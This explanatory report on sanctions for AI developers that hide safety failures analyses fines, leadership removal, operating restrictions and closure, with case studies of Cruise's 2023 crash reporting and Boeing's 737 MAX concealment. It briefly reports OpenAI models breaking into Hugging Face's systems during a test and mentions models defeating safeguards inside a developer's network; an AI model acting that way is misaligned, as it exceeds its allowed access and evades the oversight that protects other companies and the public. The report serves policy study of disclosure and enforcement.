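# Sanctions for AI developers that conceal safety failures: fines, leadership change, operating restrictions and closure

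## What counts as concealment, and what sanctions are meant to do

Sanctions for concealment are the penalties and orders that courts and regulators impose on a company that hid a danger it should have reported. Companies in aviation, nuclear power, banking, car parts and auditing have hidden such dangers, and authorities have responded in four main ways: fining the company, removing its leaders, restricting what it may do, and closing it. The same four sanctions are the obvious candidates when an artificial intelligence (AI) developer hides that one of its systems has gone wrong.

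A safety failure is an accident, a loss of control over a system, a broken safeguard or a dangerous test result that the developer had a duty, or had promised, to prevent or report. Concealment means knowingly hiding or misstating such a failure to a regulator, an auditor or the public. The companies of most concern are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies qualify.

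A sanction can close an AI company while much of the danger passes to others, a problem that the older industries mostly lacked. An airline that loses its licence stops flying, but an AI developer's main asset is its model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Anyone with access to the weight files can copy them, and the researchers who trained the model can take their methods to other employers.

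### Missed, late, partial or hidden

Developers sometimes conceal a failure, but they may also miss it, report it late or report only part of it. These cases call for different responses, although outsiders who learn of a failure months after it happened tend to call the silence a cover-up.

Writing after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, Buie-Moltz points out in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* that organisations cannot disclose behaviour they never detected. A penalty for concealment doesn't address such failures, because no one decided to hide anything. A duty to test and monitor, with a penalty for neglecting it, does help. Without that duty, a law against knowing silence gives developers a reason to avoid finding out. A developer could cancel a test because it feared the result without,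 strictly speaking, concealing anything.

A late report is true but misses its deadline, so it matters when the deadline starts to run. US-listed companies have four business days to tell shareholders about a cybersecurity incident, counted from the day they judge it material, which roughly means important enough for a reasonable investor to care. A company can therefore delay the deadline by delaying that judgement. A fine that grows with each day of delay suits ordinary lateness, provided the authority can establish when the company knew about the problem.

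Partial disclosure is harder to judge because every sentence in the report may be true. Suppose a developer tells its regulator that a model left its test environment but omits that the model then reached a customer's computers. US securities law has a category for such statements, the misleading half-truth. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies may face liability for misleading half-truths, as well as for material misstatements, in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The typical half-truth is a warning that something might happen when it already has. Whether a half-truth amounts to concealment depends on what the drafters knew and why they left the rest out.

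The remaining case is the developer that knew about a safety failure and hid it, by falsifying a record, deleting logs or lying to an auditor. Only this conduct and deliberate half-truths are concealment proper, and they are also the hardest to prove. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981), a law-review article on how to punish corporations, says intent is exceedingly difficult to prove in safety cases because violations involve questions of judgement, which the people involved can rationalise without ever telling themselves that they are breaking the law. Proof is harder still in a large company, because an engineer may know what the chief executive does not, and somebody has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

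How serious a concealment is and how much harm the failure caused are separate questions. A developer may hide a failure that hurt nobody, or honestly miss one that can kill people. Victims have a claim for any harm, whether or not the developer hid the failure. The sanction for concealment is for the deception and for what it prevented others from doing while the failure stayed hidden.

### What each sanction is for

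A sanction can serve several purposes, which people often confuse. Deterrence discourages wrongdoing by making the expected penalty exceed the expected gain. Incapacitation removes the wrongdoer's ability to repeat the wrong, even if they still want to. Repair changes the company so that it catches and reports the next failure. Compensation pays those who were harmed, and condemnation states publicly that the conduct was wrong.

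Condemnation is the disputed purpose. Some economists of law would rely on civil liability alone for companies, because they think it deters at lower cost than criminal prosecution. Defenders of corporate criminal law reply that a company, like a person, can deserve blame, and that a penalty which merely puts a price on misconduct doesn't express that blame. There was once more optimism about achieving the other purposes with companies than with people. In the early 1980s, Braithwaite and Geis argued in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control* that public disgrace, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation could succeed against corporate crime, although all four had by then been discredited as ways of controlling ordinary crime.

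Fines are mainly meant to deter. They compensate only if the money goes to the victims, and they leave the company able to do the same thing again. Fines often come with disgorgement, an order to give up the profits made through wrongdoing, or with a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges and later drop them if the company pays and meets conditions.

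Removing leaders takes away their power to hide failures at the company again and condemns them by name. It can also repair the company if their successors run it differently. How much it achieves depends on which level of the company decided to hide the failure. Coffee wrote that most corporate crime occurs at the lower and middle levels of management, and that senior executives have only a remote influence on it. If he is right, a new chief executive may inherit the same people and pressures.

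An operating restriction limits what a company may do while it stays in business, for instance by suspending a permit or capping output. It could bar an AI developer from releasing a certain model or training a larger one. Regulators commonly impose restrictions through a consent order, a binding settlement in which the company accepts the regulator's conditions. They may also require an independent monitor, who works inside the company to check that it keeps to the terms. Restrictions partly incapacitate the company and give it a reason to reform, since good conduct can end them.

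Closure completely incapacitates a company, but a buyer of an AI developer's assets could go on running the same system. Closure therefore needs to be combined with a model deletion order, which requires the destruction of a model, or of the data and algorithms derived from wrongdoing.

### When hiding pays

The economics of deterrence starts from Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974). He assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. Authorities can then change the probability that they convict an offender or the size of the punishment. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment, and said that none of the prominent theories of crime explained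 why.

Later work turned this into a rule for setting fines. Polinsky and Shavell's survey *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000) gives the standard version, which is that the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. An offender with a one-in-four chance of being caught should therefore be fined four times the harm.

Concealment needs a slight variation, because the decision comes after the failure. The company already has the bad test result or the accident on its hands. If it reports, it pays some penalty R and gives up D, the gain from hiding, which might consist of a product launch that goes ahead on time or customers who stay. If it hides, it pays a penalty F, but only if the authorities find out and can prove it, which happens with probability p. A company that simply compares averages will report only if

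R + D < pF

Suppose a company gains $300 million by hiding a safety failure, would pay a $100 million penalty for reporting it, and has a one in five chance of being caught if it hides it. Reporting costs $400 million, including the forgone gain, while hiding costs an average of one fifth of the fine for concealment. That fine must therefore exceed $2 billion to make reporting cheaper. If the company destroys its records and halves the chance of detection to one in ten, the fine must exceed $4 billion. If the company can pay only $3 billion, the largest fine it can pay has an expected cost of $300 million, which is still less than the cost of reporting, so no fine would deter it.

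The table uses invented numbers to show what happens as detection becomes less likely. For a company that can pay $3 billion, the last column shows how large the penalty for reporting a failure can get before concealing it becomes cheaper.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if reporting costs $100M | Fine needed if reporting is free | Highest workable penalty for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | above $2.0B | above $1.5B | just under $300M |
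| 10% | above $4.0B | above $3.0B | none; at zero the company breaks even |
| 5% | above $8.0B | above $6.0B | none; even full amnesty fails |

Whether a fine can deter this company from concealment, given its $100 million penalty for reporting, depends on whether the chance of detection is above or below about 13%. Disgorgement does not change that threshold. If the authorities take back the $300 million gain on top of a fine, the fine can be $300 million smaller, but the company must still be able to pay the same total.

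Coffee called the problem the deterrence trap. In his example, a company worth $10 million could gain $1 million by breaking the law. If the risk of being caught were 8%, the fine would have to be $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Unlike a person, a company that cannot pay cannot be imprisoned, so its wealth limits the threat. He thought payment by instalments would help little, because a deferred fine is a smaller fine unless the court charges a high rate of interest, and banks hesitate to lend to a newly convicted company that may soon face lawsuits. He doubted that more than a few corporations could pay $100 million. Companies have since paid fines in the billions, but the gains from concealment have grown too, and the trap depends on the ratio between those gains and what a company can pay.

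The deterrence trap arises only if detection is rare, and Coffee had reasons to think it is. The victims of many corporate wrongs never learn that they are victims. A price-fixing cartel is harder to hide than a suppressed safety finding, which can stay inside one firm. The cartel involves several companies and many employees, any of whom may talk, and new competitors keep appearing who must join or be driven out. A dangerous result from an AI developer's internal test is much more like the safety finding in this respect.

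Raising F also gives a company more reason to spend money on lowering p. In the example, halving the chance of detection from 20% to 10% saves the company $200 million in expected penalties when the fine is $2 billion, and $400 million when the fine is $4 billion. The higher fine therefore doubles what the company would be willing to pay to shred records and word messages carefully. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) and *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) develop versions of this argument. The effort spent on hiding is wasteful, and it also reduces the deterrence that the higher fine was supposed to provide. Separate penalties for destroying evidence help, but someone still has to detect the destruction.

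The reasoning so far treats the company as a single calculating person, but Coffee thought deterrence was weaker once one considered the individuals inside it. He imagined a crime with a 40% risk of apprehension, too high to attract the company. But the middle manager who must decide faces a 50% chance of dismissal if he obeys the law and misses his profit target. Dismissal would hurt him immediately and the company's conviction only indirectly, so he falsifies the figures. Engineers may suppress bad safety findings out of devotion to a project they have worked on for years. A fine on the company influences these people only if the company puts pressure on them in turn, and a company that expects no serious fine has little reason to monitor its staff closely.

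A very large fine harms shareholders, employees and customers who had no part in the wrongdoing. Coffee called this the overspill problem and expected it to make judges reluctant to impose such fines. Legislatures can also limit fines by setting a maximum penalty in an AI statute. In the inequality, F is therefore the fine the company expects a court to impose, which may be much lower than the most it could pay. Coffee concluded that authorities should pursue the company and the responsible individuals together, partly because the same evidence can be used against both and defendants have reason to implicate each other.

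### How rarely failures surface

Nobody knows p for AI developers, because calculating it would require a count of the failures that stayed hidden. There is some evidence on a related question, which is how much companies say about failures that are already public.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue drawn from media reports. They linked 307 of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies, and searched the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed with the SEC in the twelve months after each incident. Four incidents appeared in the filings as identifiable events, and three more appeared only through a resulting lawsuit or investigation. Together these seven make up 2.3% of the 307. For 278 incidents, the filings had general language about the same kind of technology or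 harm, but the language matched both in only 84 of those cases. They found nothing related to the remaining 22.

In most of the seven cases, accountants or lawyers were already involved. Zillow, the property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its robotaxi subsidiary. The count looks fairly reliable, because the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. The division into categories is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three lawsuit-only cases differently.

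The other 300 should not be read as cover-ups, because all of them were already in the press, many were probably too small to matter to investors, and no general US rule required companies to report AI incidents in that period. Chincholikar and Chawla say that their results do not show that any company broke the law. The 2.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of p, but it does suggest that a regulator would learn little about AI failures from what companies tell their investors. A regulator may well learn even less about frontier developers, since a company without public investors generally files no such reports (the study excluded 243 incidents because they involved private companies), and a database built from news stories would not include a failure that never left the laboratory.

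In the larger study, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had at least warned of the type of risk involved, using 1,901 incidents for which the company had filings both before and after the event. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, compared with 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Companies were fairly willing to say that their AI systems might fail, but they themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This fits the smaller study well, although the two draw partly on the same database and so are not fully independent.

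Auditors could raise p, but they are currently poorly placed to catch a developer determined to deceive them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and only the highest would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and put the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them.

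Much therefore depends on who else witnessed the failure. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, detected the activity, so OpenAI was not the only party that could report it. When a model defeats a safeguard inside the developer's network, employees may be the only possible witnesses.

### Credit for owning up

If authorities cannot raise the chance of detection (p) by much or the fine for concealment (F) without limit, they can still lower the penalty for reporting (R). They can do this through self-reporting credit, which reduces the penalty for a company that promptly discloses its own failure. In the example with 10% detection, cutting the penalty for reporting by $100 million encourages disclosure as much as adding $1 billion to the fine for concealment.

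Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), identified two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities save resources because they don't have to track down offenders who come forward, and the offender bears less risk because a certain sanction replaces an uncertain one. Arlen and Kraakman, in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), added that if a company is liable for whatever its employees did, any internal inquiry may turn up evidence against it, so heavier liability can lead it to investigate less. They proposed keeping companies liable but reducing the penalty for those that monitor, report and cooperate. This matters a great deal for AI developers, because a dangerous test result exists only if somebody runs the test.

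There is some evidence that the approach can work. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), studied a programme under which the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. The programme may not explain all of this improvement, since companies that volunteer may already have been trying to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Self-selection is less of a concern there because disclosure was compulsory, but the result concerns publicity and provides little evidence about leniency.

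Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be AI companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that reporting them would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared the problem to product recalls, where the manufacturer often knows of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see. Recall systems need incentives for manufacturers to come forward and credible consequences for those that do not.

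The objection to giving credit for reporting is that a developer that expects forgiveness for each failure it reports has less reason to prevent failures, and might come to treat reporting as a routine part of moving fast. This is a fair worry, but how serious it is depends on the size of the fine and the chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell answer it by tying the penalty for reporting to the expected penalty for hiding, so that reporting is only slightly the better deal. In the example, with a $3 billion fine and 20% detection, the authorities could charge a self-reporting company almost $300 million. That 90% discount would look scandalous in a headline, but the company also forgoes the $300 million gain from hiding, so the failure costs it almost $600 million, about the same as the expected fine for staying silent. At 10% detection, the expected fine only equals the gain from hiding,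 so any charge for reporting would make hiding the better deal. The authorities would then have to choose between getting reports and penalizing the failure itself until they found a way to detect more.

Credit for self-reporting should also shrink quickly with delay and end once an inquiry has begun or a leak is clearly coming. Otherwise a company could hide a failure for months, report it only after hearing that a journalist has the story, and still claim the credit. By then detection is almost certain (p is close to one), and the company would have reported the failure on almost any terms. Credit should probably also shrink for a company that keeps reporting the same failure.

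### The escalating scale

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed combining leniency and severity by arranging sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. A company that resists moves up the pyramid, while one that cooperates stays near the base or moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, where enforcement is cheap, because both sides know the regulator can impose harsher sanctions.

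Concealment fits this scheme awkwardly because the regulator moves up or down according to how the company responds, and a company that conceals is faking its response. It may stay at the lowest step for years, apparently cooperating, while the failure it hid gets worse. Proof of deliberate hiding therefore seems to justify skipping several steps, whereas the regulator can start at the lowest step if the company missed the failure or reported it late.

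The better-known weakness is in the most severe sanctions, which developers may not expect the regulator to use. A sanction that nobody believes will be used adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, however severe it is. Suppose closure would cost a developer $50 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the regulator would impose it after discovering concealment. If the chance of detection is 20%, the threat of closure has an expected cost of $100 million. A $3 billion fine that the developer considers certain on discovery has an expected cost of $600 million.

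Developers have reason to doubt that a regulator would shut them down. Closure causes the most of the overspill that Coffee described, because employees lose their jobs and every business that built on the developer's models has to find a replacement, perhaps at short notice. A government that uses the models itself, or worries about falling behind a rival country, also has reason to hold back. And the regulator would be causing this harm without being sure of removing the danger, because the weights and the researchers may end up at another company.

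Operating restrictions are a more credible threat than closure. A regulator can block the release of a single model, with most of the losses falling on the developer, and lift the block once the developer complies with the order. Where the law provides no such intermediate power, the regulator can only fine the developer or close it, and a developer that can afford the fine has little reason to take the threat of closure seriously.

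## Cruise: a robotaxi developer that withheld part of an accident

Cruise was a San Francisco company that developed driverless cars and, from 2022, charged passengers for rides in them. General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and still owned about 79% of it in 2023. After one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street in October 2023, Cruise staff described the accident to several authorities without mentioning the dragging. Over the next fourteen months, the company lost its California permits, most of its leaders and its funding, and paid three fines. No other AI developer has faced all four consequences, although public authorities imposed only the fines and the operating restrictions, and the leadership changes and the end of funding were private decisions.

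Most of the inside account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired the day after the suspension. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed their report with a state regulator that January. The lawyers interviewed no regulators, and Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, noted that Cruise paid for the work. The messages and meeting notes they collected are therefore better evidence than their conclusions about anyone's motives.

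### The accident

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street at Market Street against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching almost 8 miles per hour.

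Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, traced the second movement to a classification error. Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but to pull over after certain milder ones, including some side impacts. Just before the car hit the woman, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact of this kind. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

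Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably also have hit the woman, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. Cruise therefore had a good defence for the first impact but none for the car driving on. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and executives spent the night trying to correct them.

### Who knew, and what they told the authorities

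A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that executives learned of the dragging that night. But at 3:45 a.m., the director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman under it, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00, where participants discussed the movement. By 6:28, staff had the full 45-second video from nine cameras.

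The senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 and decided not to amend the company's public statement. An employee wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely right after the impact, although senior members of the team knew that it had not. This is the clearest concealment in the case, because people who knew the truth made a false statement to the public. The later fines, however, were for what Cruise failed to tell regulators.

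The table sets out what each audience learned, according to Quinn Emanuel's reconstruction.

| Audience | What Cruise staff said or showed on 3 October | When the audience got more |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Full video, with connection trouble; no mention of the dragging | The office did not ask for more |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | Video that cut out before the dragging; no mention of it | Full video that afternoon; written account on 3 November |
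| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise attendees recalled the full video, the DMV one that ended at the first stop; no mention of the dragging | Full video on 13 October |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Full video, several times; staff confirmed the movement when officials asked | Not needed |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Telephone call; no mention of the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Full video on 19 October |
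| Reporters | Clip that ended at the impact, and the claim that the car had stopped at once | Company blog post on 24 October |

Staff planned to play the video and wait for questions at all four meetings that day. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise described what they had missed. Quinn Emanuel called this approach fundamentally flawed but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. A company determined to hide the footage would hardly have sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after their meeting, or replayed it for city officials who might well talk to the state. The DMV did in fact first hear of the dragging from another agency.

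The evidence on the other side concerns what staff did once they saw that the plan had failed. Notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting show a deputy general counsel calling the dragging the biggest issue. After the meeting, staff marked the prepared question about it as not discussed, and a lawyer who had attended wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Colleagues also recalled hearing that people were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, though much of this was second-hand. At the least, several people recognised that a regulator might have missed the most important fact about the accident, and they did not call back to explain.

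The written reports are harder to excuse, because they did not depend on an internet connection. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the report due within a day and left out the dragging. He said, apparently truthfully, that he did not know about it. Two lawyers who received the draft for approval did know, since each had mentioned the car's second movement that same day, but nobody discussed adding it. A week later the paralegal filed the next report without any lawyer's review and wrote that there were no updates.

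In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This was a harsher description than Cruise's own lawyers had given, and it puts Cruise's written report to NHTSA within the definition of concealment. The admission does not show which individuals had that intent, because Cruise settled and avoided a trial at which prosecutors would have had to prove it.

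### A permit suspended in three weeks

The first sanction came on 24 October 2023, when the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the department received the full video. Fines took between eight and thirteen months.

The DMV's rules let it suspend a permit immediately when public safety required it, without first winning a court case or proving that anyone had lied. It said it suspended Cruise because the car's behaviour suggested that the company's other driverless vehicles might also respond unsafely when a pedestrian was involved, and because the failure to mention the dragging had made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies and explain why it had not initially shared complete and unedited data.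 Meanwhile, it could still test cars in California with a human safety driver.

A regulator that can suspend a company immediately can also make a serious mistake. The DMV and most of the Cruise staff at the meeting disagreed about which video they had watched, and a forensic search of the presenter's computer couldn't settle it. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and his colleagues asked the department for more time and did not get it. The risk of injustice was small here because the defect in the car was real and Cruise conceded that its staff had never mentioned the dragging. But if a case depended entirely on who said what in a meeting, a company could lose months of business before anyone tested the accusation. A prompt hearing should therefore follow any immediate suspension.

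### Three fines and two sets of promises

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services in the state, opened its case on 1 December 2023. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why the commission should not punish it for incomplete information and misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million, but *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported that the commission approved a $112,500 settlement on 20 June 2024. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise was charged $7,500 for each of the 15 days during which it withheld information, the maximum the commission could charge.

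A daily fine suits late reporting, but this one charged Cruise, which knew the facts and withheld them, the same amount it would have charged a company that was merely slow to send them. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), so the public record still depends largely on the lawyers Cruise hired.

Under the federal consent order of September 2024, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for several incomplete crash reports, two of them about the October accident. Cruise also amended its reports on four other crashes. For at least two years, it had to report its number of vehicles, miles driven, software updates and traffic violations, and meet with NHTSA every quarter. It also had to submit a plan for complying with the reporting rules. These conditions were more useful than the fine for preventing another omission, because they gave NHTSA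 regular information to compare with future crash reports.

In November, Cruise entered into a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that included a $500,000 criminal fine. The company promised to run a safety compliance programme, cooperate with government investigations and report to prosecutors each year.

GM itself admitted in 2015 that it had failed to disclose a deadly defect in its cars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. It forfeited $900 million, 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine, and accepted an independent monitor. The defect had killed people and the cars were in consumers' hands, so a large difference is unsurprising. Still, the comparison suggests that a deferred prosecution can carry a large financial penalty, and that prosecutors saw Cruise as a much smaller case.

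Prosecutors also explained why they were lenient. Cruise had published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents and made witnesses available. They gave it credit for cooperating but not for self-reporting, because it had offered to cooperate only after learning that the government was investigating. They also counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

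### What Cruise and its owner chose

No authority ordered those departures. Vogt left in November 2023, less than a month after the suspension. On 14 December Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce, and much of the senior leadership left the same day. By late January, eleven employees who were directly or indirectly involved in the briefings had left. GM and the Cruise board needed a team that regulators might trust with a permit. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for the departures, which shows how a state can encourage dismissals without ordering them.

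The job cuts also hit people who had nothing to do with the omission, which is the overspill that Coffee described. They hampered the investigation too, since some former employees and contractors declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel after losing their jobs. A company that dismisses people before interviewing them may lose witnesses who could explain what went wrong.

GM continued to support Cruise at first. In 2024 it planned to invest a further $850 million in the company for renewed testing, according to EVMagz's report on the CPUC fine. But Cruise recovered slowly. By November 2024 it was testing in Arizona with safety drivers and preparing to have people drive its cars manually in two Californian cities, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It had not reopened its driverless service.

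On 10 December 2024, less than a month after the deferred prosecution agreement, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension probably contributed, because Cruise went a year without driverless operation while its rival Waymo kept expanding. But robotaxis were already expensive before the accident, and GM might have stopped funding them anyway because of the losses. The closure was a commercial decision, and it left the government supervising a company's promises about safe driverless operation after the company had dropped its plans for a robotaxi service.

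### Which consequence changed conduct

The three fines came to about $2.1 million. GM put Cruise's adjusted operating loss for 2023 at about $2.7 billion, so the fines equalled roughly seven hours of losses. The settlement with the injured woman, which SFist put at $8 million, cost almost four times as much as the fines. GM's $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise was more than 200 times as large as the fines. Fines of this size would make almost no difference to the deterrence inequality for a company seeking permission to expand.

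Cruise had much to gain from avoiding controversy in October 2023. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023), dated 10 August, had widened its driverless service less than two months before the accident. On 3 October, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss a larger fleet. It is unclear whether this influenced what staff said, but it shows that the permits were worth far more to the company than any fine it later paid.

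The timing of Cruise's corrections also suggests that the suspension prompted them. On 3 October safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. The cars kept running for three more weeks. Within three days of the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations in every city, including those outside California, where the DMV had no authority. On 2 November it filed a recall covering 950 vehicles, with a software change that would have kept the car still in the October accident.

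Cruise's reporting changed in the same fortnight. On 12 October NHTSA told Cruise that it planned to open an investigation. Staff objected at a meeting the next day, with talking points describing such inquiries as punitive and bad for the company's reputation, and did not change the written reports. After the suspension, GM, Cruise's owner, pressed the company to correct the record. A Cruise lawyer still thought the next report could omit the dragging, but the chief legal officer overruled him, and Cruise filed an accurate account on 3 November, ahead of its deadline. The change was partly due to GM's pressure, not just the suspension. The fines explain almost none of it, because the first was still seven months away.

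It is unclear whether Cruise became reliably honest, because it never returned to driverless service and so never had to report a comparable accident under its new leaders. But the suspension stopped the cars and got the facts into writing, which was what the public most needed in October 2023. It worked because Cruise could not carry passengers without a permit. A regulator could not use the same sanction against an AI developer that needs no permit to release a model.

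### Where the technology and the people went

GM moved Cruise's engineering work into the group that develops its driver-assistance systems, including Super Cruise, which steers a car on mapped roads while the driver watches. In February 2025 Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff. That October GM announced that in 2028 it would start selling a car that lets the driver look away from the road, and that the system would draw on Cruise's technology. By then Vogt had co-founded a company that makes household robots.

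The terms that regulators and prosecutors announced did not restrict where former executives could work or what GM could do with the software. That seems acceptable for Cruise, because engineers had identified the defect and written a fix, and a car with a licensed driver depends less on the software than an empty one does. If the danger had come from the system's capabilities rather than its response to one kind of collision, closing the robotaxi business would have left GM with the same dangerous system.

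## Boeing: fines and settlements after deceiving the aviation regulator

Boeing misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Prosecutors settled with Boeing in 2021, decided in 2024 that it had broken the settlement, and settled again in 2025. Boeing paid far more than Cruise did, but nobody expected the government to close Boeing.

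### What the pilots' manuals left out

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the older 737, and their position under the wings made the nose pitch up in sharp, high-speed turns that airliners do not normally make with passengers. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. As first designed, MCAS could act only at about 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, so MCAS could also act around take-off and landing.

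One group at the FAA decided whether the plane was airworthy, and another decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing told the airworthiness group about the extension but did not tell the training group. In August 2016 the training group, still assuming the original design, provisionally chose a course that pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. The alternative was training in a full-flight simulator, which would have cost airlines much more and made the MAX harder to sell.

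Boeing admitted the following events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). On 15 November 2016, the MAX's chief technical pilot, whose team kept the training group informed, noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A week later he asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The FAA published the report without it in July 2017, and pilots' manuals left it out too. The two men had made an honest mistake in what they told the FAA before that November, but they concealed the truth from the regulator once they learned it.

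The messages fit Coffee's account of pressure on middle managers. In 2014 the same pilot predicted that colleagues would blame him for costing Boeing tens of millions of dollars if the FAA demanded more training. He later wrote that the programme's directives were to avoid any differences from the older plane. He and his colleague ranked well below the top of the company, but they were trying to meet a target the company had set.

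The concealment's role in causing the crashes is harder to establish. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS. Fortune (2024) reported that the Lion Air pilots in the first crash did not know about the software, while the Ethiopian Airlines pilots in the second knew about it but still could not control the plane. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas who oversaw the criminal case, ruled in October 2022 that Boeing's conspiracy had directly harmed those who died. Paul Cassell, the lawyer for many of their families, summarises the argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026): an honest account to the FAA would have led to training that prevented both crashes.

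### A $2.5 billion settlement with a $244 million penalty

News reports in January 2021 put the settlement at $2.5 billion. The criminal penalty was just under 10% of that. About 70% went to airlines that had lost money while the MAX was grounded, and Boeing could count payments it had already made to them toward that share. The table compares this agreement with the one that replaced it in 2025.

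| | January 2021 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6M | a further $243.6M |
| Compensation to airlines | $1,770M | none |
| Compensation to victims' families | $500M | $444.5M |
| Boeing's spending on its own compliance, quality and safety | not in the total | at least $455M |
| Total | $2,513.6M | about $1,143M |
| Length | three years | two years |
| Outside check inside the company | none | a consultant that Boeing hires |

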